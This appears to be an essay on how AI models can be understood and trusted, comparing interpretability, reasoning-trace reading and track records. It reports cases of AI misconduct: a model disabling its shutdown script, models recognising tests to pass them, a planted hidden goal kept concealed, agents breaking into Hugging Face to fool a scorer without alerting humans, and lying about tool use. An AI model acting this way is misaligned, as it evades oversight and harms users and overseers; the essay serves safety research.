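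The team wants researchers to try the simplest method first, even if it doesn't involve looking inside the model. One example is Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model that sometimes resisted being shut down. The researchers gave the model a series of maths problems and told it that it would be shut down when it asked for the next one. The model sometimes found and disabled the shutdown script, even when it had been told to allow the shutdown.

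After reading what the model wrote as it worked, the researchers suspected that it could not both finish the maths and obey the shutdown instruction, and sometimes gave priority to the maths. This would explain behaviour that looks like an attempt to stay alive. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model complied every time. In Woodward's terms, they had answered a what-if question by intervening. They learned something important about why the model misbehaved without identifying any neurons, but not how it weighs conflicting instructions, which they would need to know to predict what it does when the conflict is harder to spot.

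### What the team concluded about sparse autoencoders

The Google DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and regrets how it measured progress. It tracked how accurately an autoencoder could reconstruct activations using a given number of features. The team's designs improved on this measure, but nobody knew what the improvement meant. A perfect score would have been wonderful but was unrealistic, and a slightly better imperfect score was little evidence of what anyone could do with the tool.

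The team learned more when it tested the autoencoders on practical tasks. Classifiers built from a few interpretable features mostly failed to outperform ordinary probes on unfamiliar data. The team had predicted they would do better because they would be less likely to rely on accidental patterns. Results were also poor on unlearning, in which researchers try to remove particular knowledge from a model.

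The autoencoders did better when researchers did not know what they were looking for. In a project on false answers, Javier Ferrando and Oscar Obeso came across features that seemed to be active when the model knew facts about a person or thing, and others that seemed to be active when it did not. Steering with these features made the model invent facts where it would otherwise have said "I don't know", or say that it didn't know the answer to an easy question. The team moved most of its effort away from sparse autoencoders. It concluded that they are a powerful tool for discovery, but that researchers with a specific question are better off building a dataset to investigate it.

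Later work has further weakened the case for sparse autoencoders. If Cammarata is right about neurons, researchers can start with those instead of training a second network. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that in models with public weights, plain neurons steered behaviour about as well as trained methods did. Neurons also detected harmful text better than keyword searches, though usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Much of the appeal of sparse autoencoders was that they might provide cleaner directions for control, and researchers can apparently get comparable control from the model's own neurons. These findings do not mean that the autoencoders' features were wrong.

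### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team, which had been the best-known advocate of understanding whole networks by breaking them into parts, also described a change of direction on 3 December 2026, a year after DeepMind's announcement. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team now concentrates on research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on new ways of describing a model's thinking at different levels of abstraction.

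His first reasons are about the company's needs. Its staff have to understand misbehaviour, catch it during training and use, and anticipate how training will affect later models. They are also less sure that they can do this by reading what models write, since more of the reasoning may not appear in the text. And when AI systems attack real computer systems or try to cover up unauthorised actions, as some, including Claude, have done, someone has to find out why.

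These investigations fit the predict-and-intervene view less well than DeepMind's tasks do. After an incident, people want understanding-why, an explanation of why that particular event occurred. Lindsey writes that the answer often depends on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which details of its situation drove the decision. Investigators can answer a what-if question of Woodward's kind by changing a detail, rerunning the scenario and checking whether the model does the same thing. But a technique that prevents future attacks would not satisfy investigators if it didn't explain why this one happened. The team's list still includes some basic science, including research into how models generalise from their training.

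### The test that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised

A case from 2025 helped shape both laboratories' hopes for partial understanding. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that goes against its developers' intentions. Google DeepMind uses the case to introduce its argument, and reports that the measured rate of such behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action to pass them.

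Lindsey's team dealt with this by steering. The method needs two prompts that differ mainly in the concept of interest, such as one that suggests a test and one that suggests ordinary use. Researchers run both, record the activations at some layer and subtract one set from the other:

v = h(test) − h(ordinary use)

The result is a direction that roughly stands for "this is a test". While the model works on a new problem, they subtract some multiple of it from the activations:

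h′ = h − αv

Here *h* is the original activation vector, *h′* is the altered one, and α sets the size of the change. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction like this from Sonnet 4.5's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to roughly 8%. The most effective direction came from a single pair of prompts. Sparse autoencoders did no better, despite the effort researchers had put into them.

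The result shows that the model would have behaved worse if it had been less inclined to treat the situation as a test. This is good evidence that its perfect score did not show good character, and it should worry anyone who judges a model by its test record.

It's less clear what the 8% measures. The steering only partly removed the problem, so the model may still have recognised some tests, and the true rate could be higher. The steering could also have had side effects that made the model behave badly, in which case the true rate could be lower. Google DeepMind calls this the core difficulty with such experiments. One way to check for side effects is to steer with unrelated directions of the same strength and see whether bad behaviour also rises.

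Several steering directions completely stopped the model from remarking that it was being tested, yet did not lead it to attempt blackmail, one of the misbehaviours the researchers were looking for. Perhaps those directions removed only the remarks and left the recognition in place. Or perhaps they removed the recognition too, and the direction that produced blackmail had some other effect as well. To decide between these explanations, researchers would need to know how the model recognises a test and how that recognition affects what it does next. The steering result does not show this, so a mechanist would say they understand very little about the case. Even so, they understood enough to know that the original test had failed.

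### Looking for a goal that someone has hidden

In a 2025 experiment, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a language model a hidden goal and asked other researchers to find it. Marks and his colleagues knew the right answer in advance, whereas nobody did in the Sonnet 4.5 case.

The goal concerned reward models, programs that score a language model's answers during training. The researchers wrote documents describing made-up flaws in these programs, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They trained the model on the documents and then trained it to exploit the flaws, until it added chocolate to dishes where chocolate did not belong. They also trained it not to admit what it was doing.

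Four teams who knew nothing about the goal then investigated the model. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the goal. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to get around the model's training, and searches of the data. The fourth team could only send prompts and read the replies, and it did not find the goal.

This is a much better test of understanding than a score for rewriting activations, because a team's answer can be shown to be wrong. But the result does not show that looking inside the model made the difference. The training data included the documents about reward models, so a team could find them with a good search and learn the goal without examining any activations. The fourth team lacked both the weights and the data, and with only one such team, its failure may have been partly bad luck.

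A successor, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), separates the two kinds of access more clearly. It describes a tool trained to turn activations into written descriptions. AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model did better with the tool, and could succeed even without access to the model's training data. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron of an altered model with the same neuron in the original, which also helped an auditor find behaviour trained into the altered model.

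In all of these experiments, someone had planted something specific in the model for others to find. A commercial model may have acquired its undesirable behaviors gradually from millions of examples, and there may be no single goal behind them. Nobody knows yet how well auditors' skill at finding planted goals carries over to such models, and by Stuart's measure, their understanding depends on how well it does.

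### Prediction and control without explanation

Tide tables raise a standard objection to equating understanding with prediction. Coastal people predicted high water from local records long before Newton explained the tides by the pull of the Moon and the Sun. A sailor with a good table knows when she can leave harbour, but the table does not explain why the sea rises.

Defenders of the view can reply that it requires intervention as well as prediction. The sailor cannot tell from a table of past regularities what would happen if engineers dredged the harbour or built a barrier across its mouth. She can answer one kind of question very accurately and almost no others, so Kuorikoski and Ylikoski would say that she understands little.

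Drugs are a harder case. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it worked. They could predict that it would reduce a patient's pain and intervene by giving it to her. In 1971, John Vane showed that aspirin stops the body from making prostaglandins, substances that contribute to pain and inflammation. Most people would say that doctors did not understand why aspirin worked until then.

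A defender of this view can reply that understanding comes in degrees. Vane's discovery let doctors answer more questions. They could now explain, for example, that aspirin irritates the stomach because it reduces the prostaglandins that help protect the lining. The discovery also suggested which other drugs might relieve pain in the same way. This is a good reply, but it concedes much of the mechanists' case. If knowing a mechanism is valuable because it lets people answer so many what-if questions at once, then researchers who can only steer a model are roughly where doctors were before 1971. They may be able to get the result they want, but they will find it much harder to say what else the intervention does.

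### When the measure takes over

A measure stops being a good one once people start aiming at it (Goodhart's law), so researchers who judge their work by results on a task can end up improving only those results. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that only catches a model when it writes something like "I should lie now". The detector could score very well on a test full of such admissions but miss a model that deceived people more carefully.

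Unlearning provides a real example. Shone and Dunlap examined models that other researchers had trained to forget dangerous knowledge about hacking. These models did worse on a test of that knowledge, as intended, but most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Anyone who looked only at the scores would have believed they could control what the model knew.

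The Sonnet 4.5 experiment could have gone wrong in a similar way, because the researchers had many directions to choose from, with different effects. If they had searched for the one that produced the most blackmail, the final rate would have reflected their search as much as the model. Google DeepMind accepts tuning a direction to suppress the recognition of tests, but warns against tuning it to produce a particular rate of misbehaviour.

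One critic has called the DeepMind programme a trap because it compares work on a model's internals, which takes a lot of time and resources, with easier methods such as rewriting the prompt. If the easier methods perform better, the internal work looks like a failure even if it taught researchers something about the model. Internal work that performs better may still have taught them nothing. The critic argues that understanding and results are separate measures of success, and that a programme that pursues both ends up pursuing only results because they are easier to measure. The critic therefore thinks researchers should commit to one or the other.

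Google DeepMind had already answered part of this in its post, saying that a proxy task can simply be a prediction that follows from an explanation and could turn out to be false. For instance, some researchers have claimed that a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses a request. If so, ablating that direction should make the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Such an experiment tests the explanation directly, and it doesn't have to outperform a simpler method to be informative.

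A project by Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin on what a model learns when developers train it to reason at length shows how this can work. They compared a reasoning model with the original model it came from and found that the two mostly produced similar words. The large differences came at the start of certain sentences, especially ones beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model stops to reconsider. When they let the original model continue from "Wait", it was fairly good at reconsidering too. They guessed that it already had the skill but did not use it at the right times. To test this, they had the original model write while the reasoning model only signalled when to reconsider, and the pair recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

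The result is evidence about what the training changed, and a different result would have counted against the idea. So proxy tasks need not displace understanding. The critic's worry about what researchers will choose to work on is harder to dismiss, because Google DeepMind also says that work on today's models contributes to safety mostly by finding methods that work, and that comparing against simple baselines is crucial for this kind of research. A team that follows this advice has a good reason to drop a project that explains a great deal about one model but does no better than a well-written prompt.

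## The view that written reasoning shows why a model acts

When Google DeepMind's researchers wanted to know why Gemini 2.5 Pro had disabled a shutdown script, they began by reading what it had written as it worked. People who hold the third view think this is often the right place to look. If a woman takes an umbrella because she thinks it will rain and wants to stay dry, we can accept that explanation without scanning her brain. On this view, a reasoning trace can explain a model's action in much the same way.

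The view depends on a philosophical claim, that giving reasons counts as explaining, and a technical claim, that the reasons a model writes down are related to what it does.

### Explaining by beliefs and aims

Dennett described three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, a person uses the laws of physics and the thing's physical makeup. From the design stance, she considers what its parts are for, as she might with a diagram of a chainsaw. From the intentional stance, she treats it as a rational agent, works out what it should believe and want, and predicts that it will act accordingly. Predicting a chess computer's move from the physical stance would require tracking its electrons. From the intentional stance, an opponent lists the 20 or 30 available moves, ranks them, and expects the computer to make one of the best few.

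Dennett is willing to say the computer wants to win if treating it that way makes it much easier to predict, even if nobody has found a belief stored inside it. His position is close to the view that understanding is prediction, but an explanation by reasons also lets people judge whether the move was good.

Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, applies the idea to people affected by automated decisions, such as a prisoner whom a computer has scored as likely to reoffend. He argues that they mainly need to know whether the decision was justified, and that an account of beliefs and aims is often enough to judge this. For example, if a council bans tall buildings, a record that most members believed the ban would protect the area's recreational facilities, and wanted to protect them, would be far more useful than scans of the members' brains as they voted. Zerilli thinks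 the same standard should normally apply to a machine's explanations when it takes over an official's job.

He requires more than a reason that sounds good. The explanation must be short enough to grasp, and it must let people predict what the system would do in other cases at least as well as officials' stated reasons predict what officials do. Prediction matters because a reason explains a decision only if it played a part in it. One of his examples is a network that distinguished wolves from huskies by looking for snow, which appeared in the background of most of its training photographs of wolves. In terms of beliefs, the network took snow as a sign of a wolf, and the picture it was classifying had snow in it. Anyone can see that this is a bad reason without knowing about the network's layers.

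Zerilli accepts that reasons are sometimes not enough. One medical system found that patients with asthma were more likely to recover from pneumonia. People who knew of this "belief" could not judge it until they realised that hospitals treat asthmatics more aggressively. Engineers repairing a faulty system also need to know how it works.

In Zerilli's examples, though, researchers worked out a system's reasons by studying it from outside, whereas a language model supplies its own. He notes that a parole officer might secretly have ties to a prisoner, but says machine learning systems are not sophisticated enough to have deceptive motives. That was a fair assumption about the classifiers he was discussing. But some of today's language-model agents have planned how to mislead the programs that grade them, so an agent's stated reasons need checking as much as a parole officer's do.

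### Why a long calculation has to pass through the text

The technical claim is easiest to defend for hard problems. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that a transformer cannot do a long enough chain of reasoning without writing some of it down.

The model runs through its stack of layers once for each token. Each layer can use only what the layers below it have computed, even when attention draws on earlier positions in the text, so no other layer can use a result that first appears in the top layer during that pass. Such a result can reach the lower layers only through the token the model writes, which enters the bottom layer as part of the text and is then processed by the whole stack.

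Suppose a model has L layers and each can complete at most s steps of a calculation in which every step needs the result of the one before. One pass can then cover at most L × s steps. A calculation of T steps therefore needs at least T/(L × s) passes, rounded up, and the model has to carry its progress from one pass to the next in the text.

For example, take the number 123 and a list of 200 other numbers. For each number on the list, square the current result, add the number, and keep the last three digits. If the list begins 7, 4, 9, the calculation begins like this:

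123² + 7 = 15,136, which leaves 136

136² + 4 = 18,500, which leaves 500

500² + 9 = 250,009, which leaves 9

No one can square 500 until they have worked out that the second line ends in 500. A model with 80 layers that managed one line per layer would complete 80 lines in a pass, so it would need three passes to finish the list and would have to write down at least two intermediate results. A real model would probably write down many more, since one squaring is likely to take several layers. Changing one of those written results would usually change the final answer too, because the trace is part of the calculation.

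Some experimental evidence supports this view. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (Šekrst, 2026) cites work by Sathyanarayanan and colleagues, who found that a trace influenced the answer more when the problem needed more computation and when developers had trained the model specifically to reason.

Korbak and colleagues also give a reason to expect some candour in the trace. Developers usually train reasoning models by rewarding only the final answer, so training shapes the trace mainly through how it helps the model get the answer right. The trace can therefore contain things that developers would penalise in an answer. For example, models about to exploit a flaw in their training have written "Let's hack" in their traces.

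### Where the argument stops

The argument does not cover easy tasks. A model can name the capital of Texas in one pass, and if it writes a paragraph of reasoning first, it does so out of habit. Korbak and colleagues distinguish this propensity to think out loud from the necessity of doing so, and expect the propensity to be less robust. Training could remove it, for instance by rewarding shorter traces.

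It can also be hard to tell which tasks are easy. Finding the last digit of 3²⁰⁰ seems to take 200 multiplications, but the last digits of the powers of 3 repeat in the pattern 3, 9, 7, 1, and 200 is a multiple of 4, so the answer is 1. A model that has learned such a shortcut doesn't need the long calculation, though it may still write it out. Šekrst argues that as models get stronger, they can more often solve a problem internally and write a plausible explanation afterwards. If so, a task that guarantees an informative trace from one model may not guarantee one from its successor. Some harmful actions, such as revealing a password, need hardly any reasoning.

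The limit on serial steps also depends on the model's design. Researchers have built networks that feed their internal vectors back in for further processing without first turning them into words, and such a model could reason at length without writing anything.

Even when a model has to store something in the text, the serial argument does not show that people can read it. A model could in principle write "apple" to record the number 136. Korbak and colleagues think today's models mostly use words as people do because they learned from human writing, but training that rewards only correct answers does not particularly encourage readable reasoning. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes separate measures of legibility (how easily a person can follow a trace) and coverage (how much of the necessary reasoning it contains). The serial argument is evidence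 for some coverage but not for legibility.

A model that has to write out some of its reasoning may still leave out the part people care about most. For example, a model planning a fraud might have to write out the arithmetic but not what the money is for. This is why Korbak and colleagues call traces a "fragile" opportunity and ask developers to consider the effect on traces before changing how they train or build their models.

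### What investigators inferred about the Hugging Face attack

The most ambitious attempt so far to explain AI behaviour by reasons came after OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI trying to find out why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions, including their raw reasoning traces, and on tens of thousands of messages between agents.

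METR concluded that the agents mostly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers to the test. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete in the permitted way. Within hours of making contact with one another, they had worked out how to produce the codes that counted as proof of success, but they carried on. Their traces show that they did so because they believed the scorer would also read the record of their actions and fail anyone who had obtained a code improperly, so they looked for a way to fool it. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not set up any such check.

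A false belief and an aim together explain behaviour that would otherwise look pointless, which is the kind of explanation the intentional stance is meant to provide. It is hard to see how anyone could have found it from a list of the agents' actions or a diagram of their circuits.

METR had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest time. The model found signs of interest in the scorer in 97 of them, in solutions or records of other attempts in 89, and in helping other agents in 21. An agent could have several motives, but the main one seemed to be understanding the scorer for about 60 agents and finding solutions or other agents' records for about 30. The investigators warned that these two motives were often hard to tell apart and that they had not had time to check the classifications in detail.

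They were more confident that agents often recognised that they were doing something nobody had authorised. One agent wrote that attacking outside systems was "outside intended scope", then went ahead because its task was impossible and other agents were doing the same. METR called the evidence for this strong, although it came from scans of only 10 to 30 records. A scan of all the records found between three and six cases in which an agent considered telling a human what was happening, but none of those agents did.

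One reason to take the traces seriously is that they often matched what the agents did next. For example, one agent wrote that it should not reboot or delete Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risks, and as far as METR knows it never did, though it continued to take part in the attack. Another reason is that the agents did not seem to try to disguise their reasoning, even though at least 96 records contained actions they had faked. METR is not sure why. One possibility is that OpenAI tries to avoid training on reasoning traces, so the agents had not learned to write them with readers in mind.

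The analysis is weaker evidence than the traces. There was far too much text for three people to read, so GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, did most of the reading. Some of the attacking agents were copies of the same model. As a reader, GPT-5.6 Sol made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

They also could not test their explanation by intervening. OpenAI had deactivated the main model involved, so nobody could tell an agent that the scorer would not read its record and see whether it still joined the attack. And because the agents were in constant contact, traces that mention the same motive are not independent pieces of evidence. The interest in the scorer is still hard to dismiss, since it fits both what the agents wrote and the projects they worked on together, but the split between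 60 and 30 is much less certain.

### The case against reading traces as explanations

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue that people trust traces far too easily. They examined 1,000 recent papers that used reasoning traces and estimated that 244 treated the trace as a way of making a model interpretable. Among papers on medical AI, 16 out of 42 did so. Traces are tempting to trust because they read well. *Unreliable narrators* (2026), an explainer from the Canadian research institute Amii, compares them to a tutor talking a student through a problem.

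Barez and colleagues consider a trace faithful only if its steps are sound, the answer depends on them, and it discloses the factors that mattered. They doubt that traces can reliably do this, because a transformer computes many things at once and text is sequential. A model asked for the square root of 144 might simultaneously recall that 12 × 12 = 144, apply a procedure, and match the question to similar ones from its training. If someone deletes the line "144 = 12 × 12" from the trace, the model still answers 12. In another of their examples, a model writes that the longest side of a triangle is 16 but uses the correct value of 13 in a later step without comment, so it must have made the correction outside the text.

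These are good reasons not to treat a trace as a complete account. But a model could do either sum in a single pass, so the serial argument doesn't apply to them. Barez and colleagues discuss the possibility that the trace is part of the computation on complex tasks, which they say would be a reason to judge faithfulness task by task. They recommend changing or removing steps in a trace to see whether the answer changes, as it usually would in the 200-step calculation.

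Their requirement that a trace disclose what mattered is more controversial. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) reply in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a trace can be faithful without mentioning a hint that someone put in the prompt. Leaving something out is different from saying something false, and every human explanation leaves things out, but whether an omission matters depends on who is asking. For example, a loan applicant refused partly because of her postcode would most need to know about the postcode, even if her debts counted too.

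Subbarao Kambhampati's research group at Arizona State University goes further and argues that nobody should read these intermediate tokens as thoughts. The group trained some small models on problems paired with correct step-by-step traces, and others on problems paired with corrupted traces unrelated to the problem. Barez and colleagues report that the models trained on corrupted traces did about as well as those trained on correct ones. Other researchers have improved models' performance by adding meaningless filler, such as rows of dots. Perhaps much of the benefit of "thinking" comes from having more room to compute, whatever the words are.

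The filler results are consistent with the serial argument. Extra dots give a model more positions at which to compute in parallel, but the dot is the same whatever the model computes, so it cannot carry a result from the last layer back to the first. The corrupted traces are a bigger problem. One can reply that the group's models learned their traces from scratch, while a commercial model has first learned what words ordinarily mean from an enormous amount of text. Even so, the experiment shows that a trace can help a model without describing how it reached its answer, so a model's success with a trace is not evidence that the trace means what it appears to mean.

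### Are people's reasons any better?

A common reply is that people are also unreliable about their own reasons, and we find their explanations useful anyway. The classic evidence of this unreliability comes from the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, in *Telling more than we can know* (1977). In one experiment, they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and nearly everyone denied that it could have made a difference when the researchers asked about it directly.

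Language models have done something very similar. Barez and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which Turpin and colleagues arranged multiple-choice questions so that the right answer was always in the same place. On later questions, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked the answer in that place even when it was wrong, and their traces contained arguments for that answer but no mention of its position.

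The comparison gives defenders of traces only limited support. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people asked to explain a choice often just name a plausible cause of such a choice. In other experiments, people who had only heard a situation described gave much the same explanations as those who had been in it. If a trace works the same way, readers learn little from it about the model that they could not have guessed.

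But Nisbett and Wilson accepted that a person usually knows what she is paying attention to and what she plans to do, which an outsider may not. In 1980, Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people report their thinking much more accurately when they think aloud during a task than when someone asks them afterwards why they did something. Someone doing a long sum aloud has to say the right intermediate numbers or she'll lose her place, whereas a shopper who has picked a pair of stockings has no intermediate steps to report. The comparison with people therefore supports trusting the trace of a long calculation or a complicated plan, which is more like the sum, and distrusting a few sentences of reasoning attached to a quick judgement, which are more like the shopper's explanation.

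It also leaves out that people rarely take one another's reasons on trust. If an employer says he rejected a woman because she lacked experience, a tribunal can check whether he hired men who had less. That comparison relies on his past decisions, so it works whether or not he believes his own explanation.

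## The view that a good track record can replace understanding

Some philosophers think people can judge an AI system by its track record, much as a tribunal can judge an employer by his past decisions without accepting his account of them. On their view, a bank can have good grounds to rely on a lending model with ten years of audited decisions, even if nobody can explain any of its refusals. They accept that understanding is valuable, but they think reliability alone can justify reliance.

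### Reliable processes

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek defend this position for computer simulations in *Grounds for trust*. They agree with Humphreys that no human can check every step of a large simulation. If scientists had to do so to be justified in believing a result, they would not be justified in believing most of their simulations. Durán and Formanek avoid this conclusion by adapting the philosopher Alvin Goldman's view that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, one that tends to produce true beliefs. In their version, called computational reliabilism, the process is the simulation.

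Goldman's example is an espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good cup today, it will probably make a good one tomorrow, whereas a good cup from an unreliable machine is just luck. The person drinking the coffee does not need to know anything about pumps and valves.

Goldman required only that a process be reliable, not that people could show it was. Durán and Formanek are stricter and expect researchers to have reasons for trusting a simulation. They describe four sources of such reasons. The strongest is verification and validation. Verification checks that the program correctly carries out the mathematical model, and validation compares the results with measurements of the world. The second is robustness analysis, in which researchers build several different models of the same thing. A result that appears in all of them is unlikely to come from a quirk of one. The third is a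 history of successes and failures. The fourth is expert judgement, which is weak on its own because experts can be idiosyncratic. Each source must also be reliable, and Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where this chain of checks ends.

Durán has since extended the theory from simulations to algorithms in general, as an alternative to justifying an algorithm by showing how it works inside. The theory fits language models less well than simulations. Verification requires a mathematical model for the program to match, such as the equations for airflow over a wing, and nobody has equations for a good answer to a medical question. Agreement between language models is also weaker evidence than agreement between simulations, because different companies train their models on much of the same text, and the models may make the same mistakes. Most of the case for relying on a language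 model therefore has to come from validation and history.

### Evidence from medicine

The philosopher Alex John London argues that doctors have always relied on treatments they could not explain. One of his examples is lithium, which psychiatrists have prescribed for more than half a century to steady the moods of people with bipolar disorder. The psychiatrist John Cade reported in 1949 that it calmed patients with mania. Controlled trials later confirmed that it helped, but researchers are still not certain how it works.

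London thinks that trial results in medicine are often more trustworthy than the theories meant to explain them. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, and about half of those that reach the final stage of trials fail there, even though their developers usually had a theory of why they should work. London calls a blanket preference for readable AI models over more accurate ones a "lethal prejudice", because doctors would miss diagnoses that they would have made with the more accurate ones.

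In reply, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) argue in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* that designers have a reason to build interpretable systems simply because clinicians may prefer them. An accurate system does patients no good if their doctors ignore it. But this reason depends on doctors' preferences, and London could answer that good trials might change them.

London wants regulators to restrict each system to the tasks it has been tested on, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions. He also wants trials against standard care and further checks after deployment, so that doctors don't trust a system just because it has a high score. He applies this reasoning to the pneumonia system that rated asthmatics as low-risk. Its ratings were right for patients who got the usual hospital care, but would have been a dangerous guide to who could safely go home. London attributes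 the danger to using the data for a decision they didn't suit, not to the model being hard to read.

A company could follow these rules for a program that reads retinal scans. It is much harder to see how it could follow them for an assistant that drafts contracts and edits software, because nobody has a list of what people will ask the assistant to do.

Lithium also shows how much care this kind of reliance can take. An effective dose is close to a poisonous one, so doctors regularly test patients' blood. Common painkillers such as ibuprofen can make lithium build up in the body, so a patient who has taken lithium safely for years may fall seriously ill after she starts taking ibuprofen for back pain.

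### Reaching the same aims by other means

Maya Krishnan argues more generally against treating interpretability as a goal. According to Beisbart and Räz, she holds that people should directly pursue the aims it is supposed to serve, such as justifying the use of a model or dealing with discrimination, because they can state those aims without mentioning interpretability.

The case of the bank that refused a loan partly because of the applicant's postcode supports her view. The bank could repeat the auditor's test on thousands of applications and retrain the model until the postcode made no difference, without finding the circuit responsible.

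Beisbart and Räz think Krishnan's conclusion is too quick, because understanding may be worth having for its own sake and interpretability may be useful as a means to many different ends. Their second point seems right in this case. The auditor tested postcodes because somebody suspected that postcodes mattered. If the model also penalised people who wrote in short sentences, the bank would need another test and a reason to think of it. An account of how the model makes decisions might provide both, but nobody has such an account for large models yet.

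### What 3,000 clean trials support

A track record can support a precise claim about a system's failure rate. Suppose testers run a model *n* times and it never fails. If its true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher the failure rate, the more surprising a clean record would be. Statisticians often draw the line at 5% and ask which failure rate would produce a clean record exactly that often:

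(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a model completes 3,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/3,000, or 0.1%. A model that failed more often than once in 1,000 trials would have less than a 5% chance of completing all 3,000 without a failure. If it failed once in the 3,000 trials, the bound would rise to about 0.16%.

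The testers don't need to know how the model works inside, and the same formula works for light bulbs. However, a service that handles a million conversations a day could still fail nearly 1,000 times a day with a failure rate just under 0.1%. To support a claim that the rate is below one in 10 million, testers would need 30 million trials without a failure.

The formula assumes that the trials are independent, that they are a fair sample of the conditions in which people will use the system, that the system does not change, and that somebody notices every failure. All four assumptions are doubtful for current AI systems.

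### Trials that resemble one another

Testers often write a small number of scenarios and then vary the details. Suppose the 3,000 trials consist of 100 scenarios with 30 versions of each. If the model always treats the versions of a scenario alike, the trials count as only 100 independent ones, and the upper bound is about 3% instead of 0.1%. In practice, the bound will usually be between these two figures.

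Failures in real use may not be independent. Copies of a model have the same weights, so an input that makes one copy fail will probably make others fail too. Agents can also influence one another, as they did during the attack on Hugging Face. Someone who knew only the average failure rate would not have expected hundreds of agents to fail together.

### New conditions and new versions

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on difficult problems for long periods. When a limited group inside the company used the model, it failed in ways the existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, then built new tests and monitoring before partly restoring access. The older tests may have been a fair sample of shorter tasks, but a model that works for longer has more opportunities to do something unwanted.

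Developers also replace their models every few months. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI measured how often successive versions of ChatGPT's reasoning model misbehaved in real conversations. The table gives each version's rate per 100,000 replies for four kinds of prohibited content.

| Prohibited content | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
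|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 69.4 | 53.0 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
| Self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |

The rate for hate more than tripled, then halved, then doubled. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the rates of 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour the researchers tracked rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Lying about the use of tools, for example, rose from 65 to 207 per 100,000. Rates also varied while a single model was in use, often by more than they changed from one model to the next. OpenAI was adjusting the models' standing instructions during that time, which makes the comparison uncertain but also means that a product can change without changing its name.

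A later update shows the same problem in agents that write software. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, OpenAI tried GPT-5.6 Sol on real coding tasks from its employees. In about one task in 400, the model did something a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as uploading sensitive data to an unapproved service. Its predecessor, GPT-5.5, did this much less often. A customer who had used GPT-5.5 without trouble for months would have had little reason to expect the increase.

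### Rare failures that cost a great deal

Humphreys objects to reliabilism because some errors are serious even though they are statistically insignificant. Suppose a face-recognition program that is nearly always right identifies an innocent person as a crime suspect. People may reasonably stop calling it reliable, even though one mistake hardly changes its accuracy.

A reliabilist can reply that people should weigh failures by how much harm they do. This is sensible, but it requires a much longer track record. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations and does £1 billion of damage costs an average of £100 per conversation, which is far more than most conversations are worth. Williams and colleagues warn that a test of one million conversations would be unlikely to reveal a failure this rare. If the conversations were independent, the test would miss it about 90% of the time.

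### When a model recognises a test

A clean record is also misleading if the model behaves well because it knows it is being tested. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that this recognition, called evaluation awareness, has already influenced the results of alignment tests. Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from treating a situation as a test made it misbehave more.

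Williams and colleagues found that tests are very easy to tell apart from real use. They gave GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each one came from a test. It answered yes for 98.9–100% of records from six kinds of traditional test, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. It seemed to rely mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. Because the researchers asked directly, this does not show that the model had recognized the tests while working on them. But in tests designed to reveal scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers' intentions, 26.8% of its reasoning traces contained explicit mentions of being evaluated, compared with 0.018% in real use.

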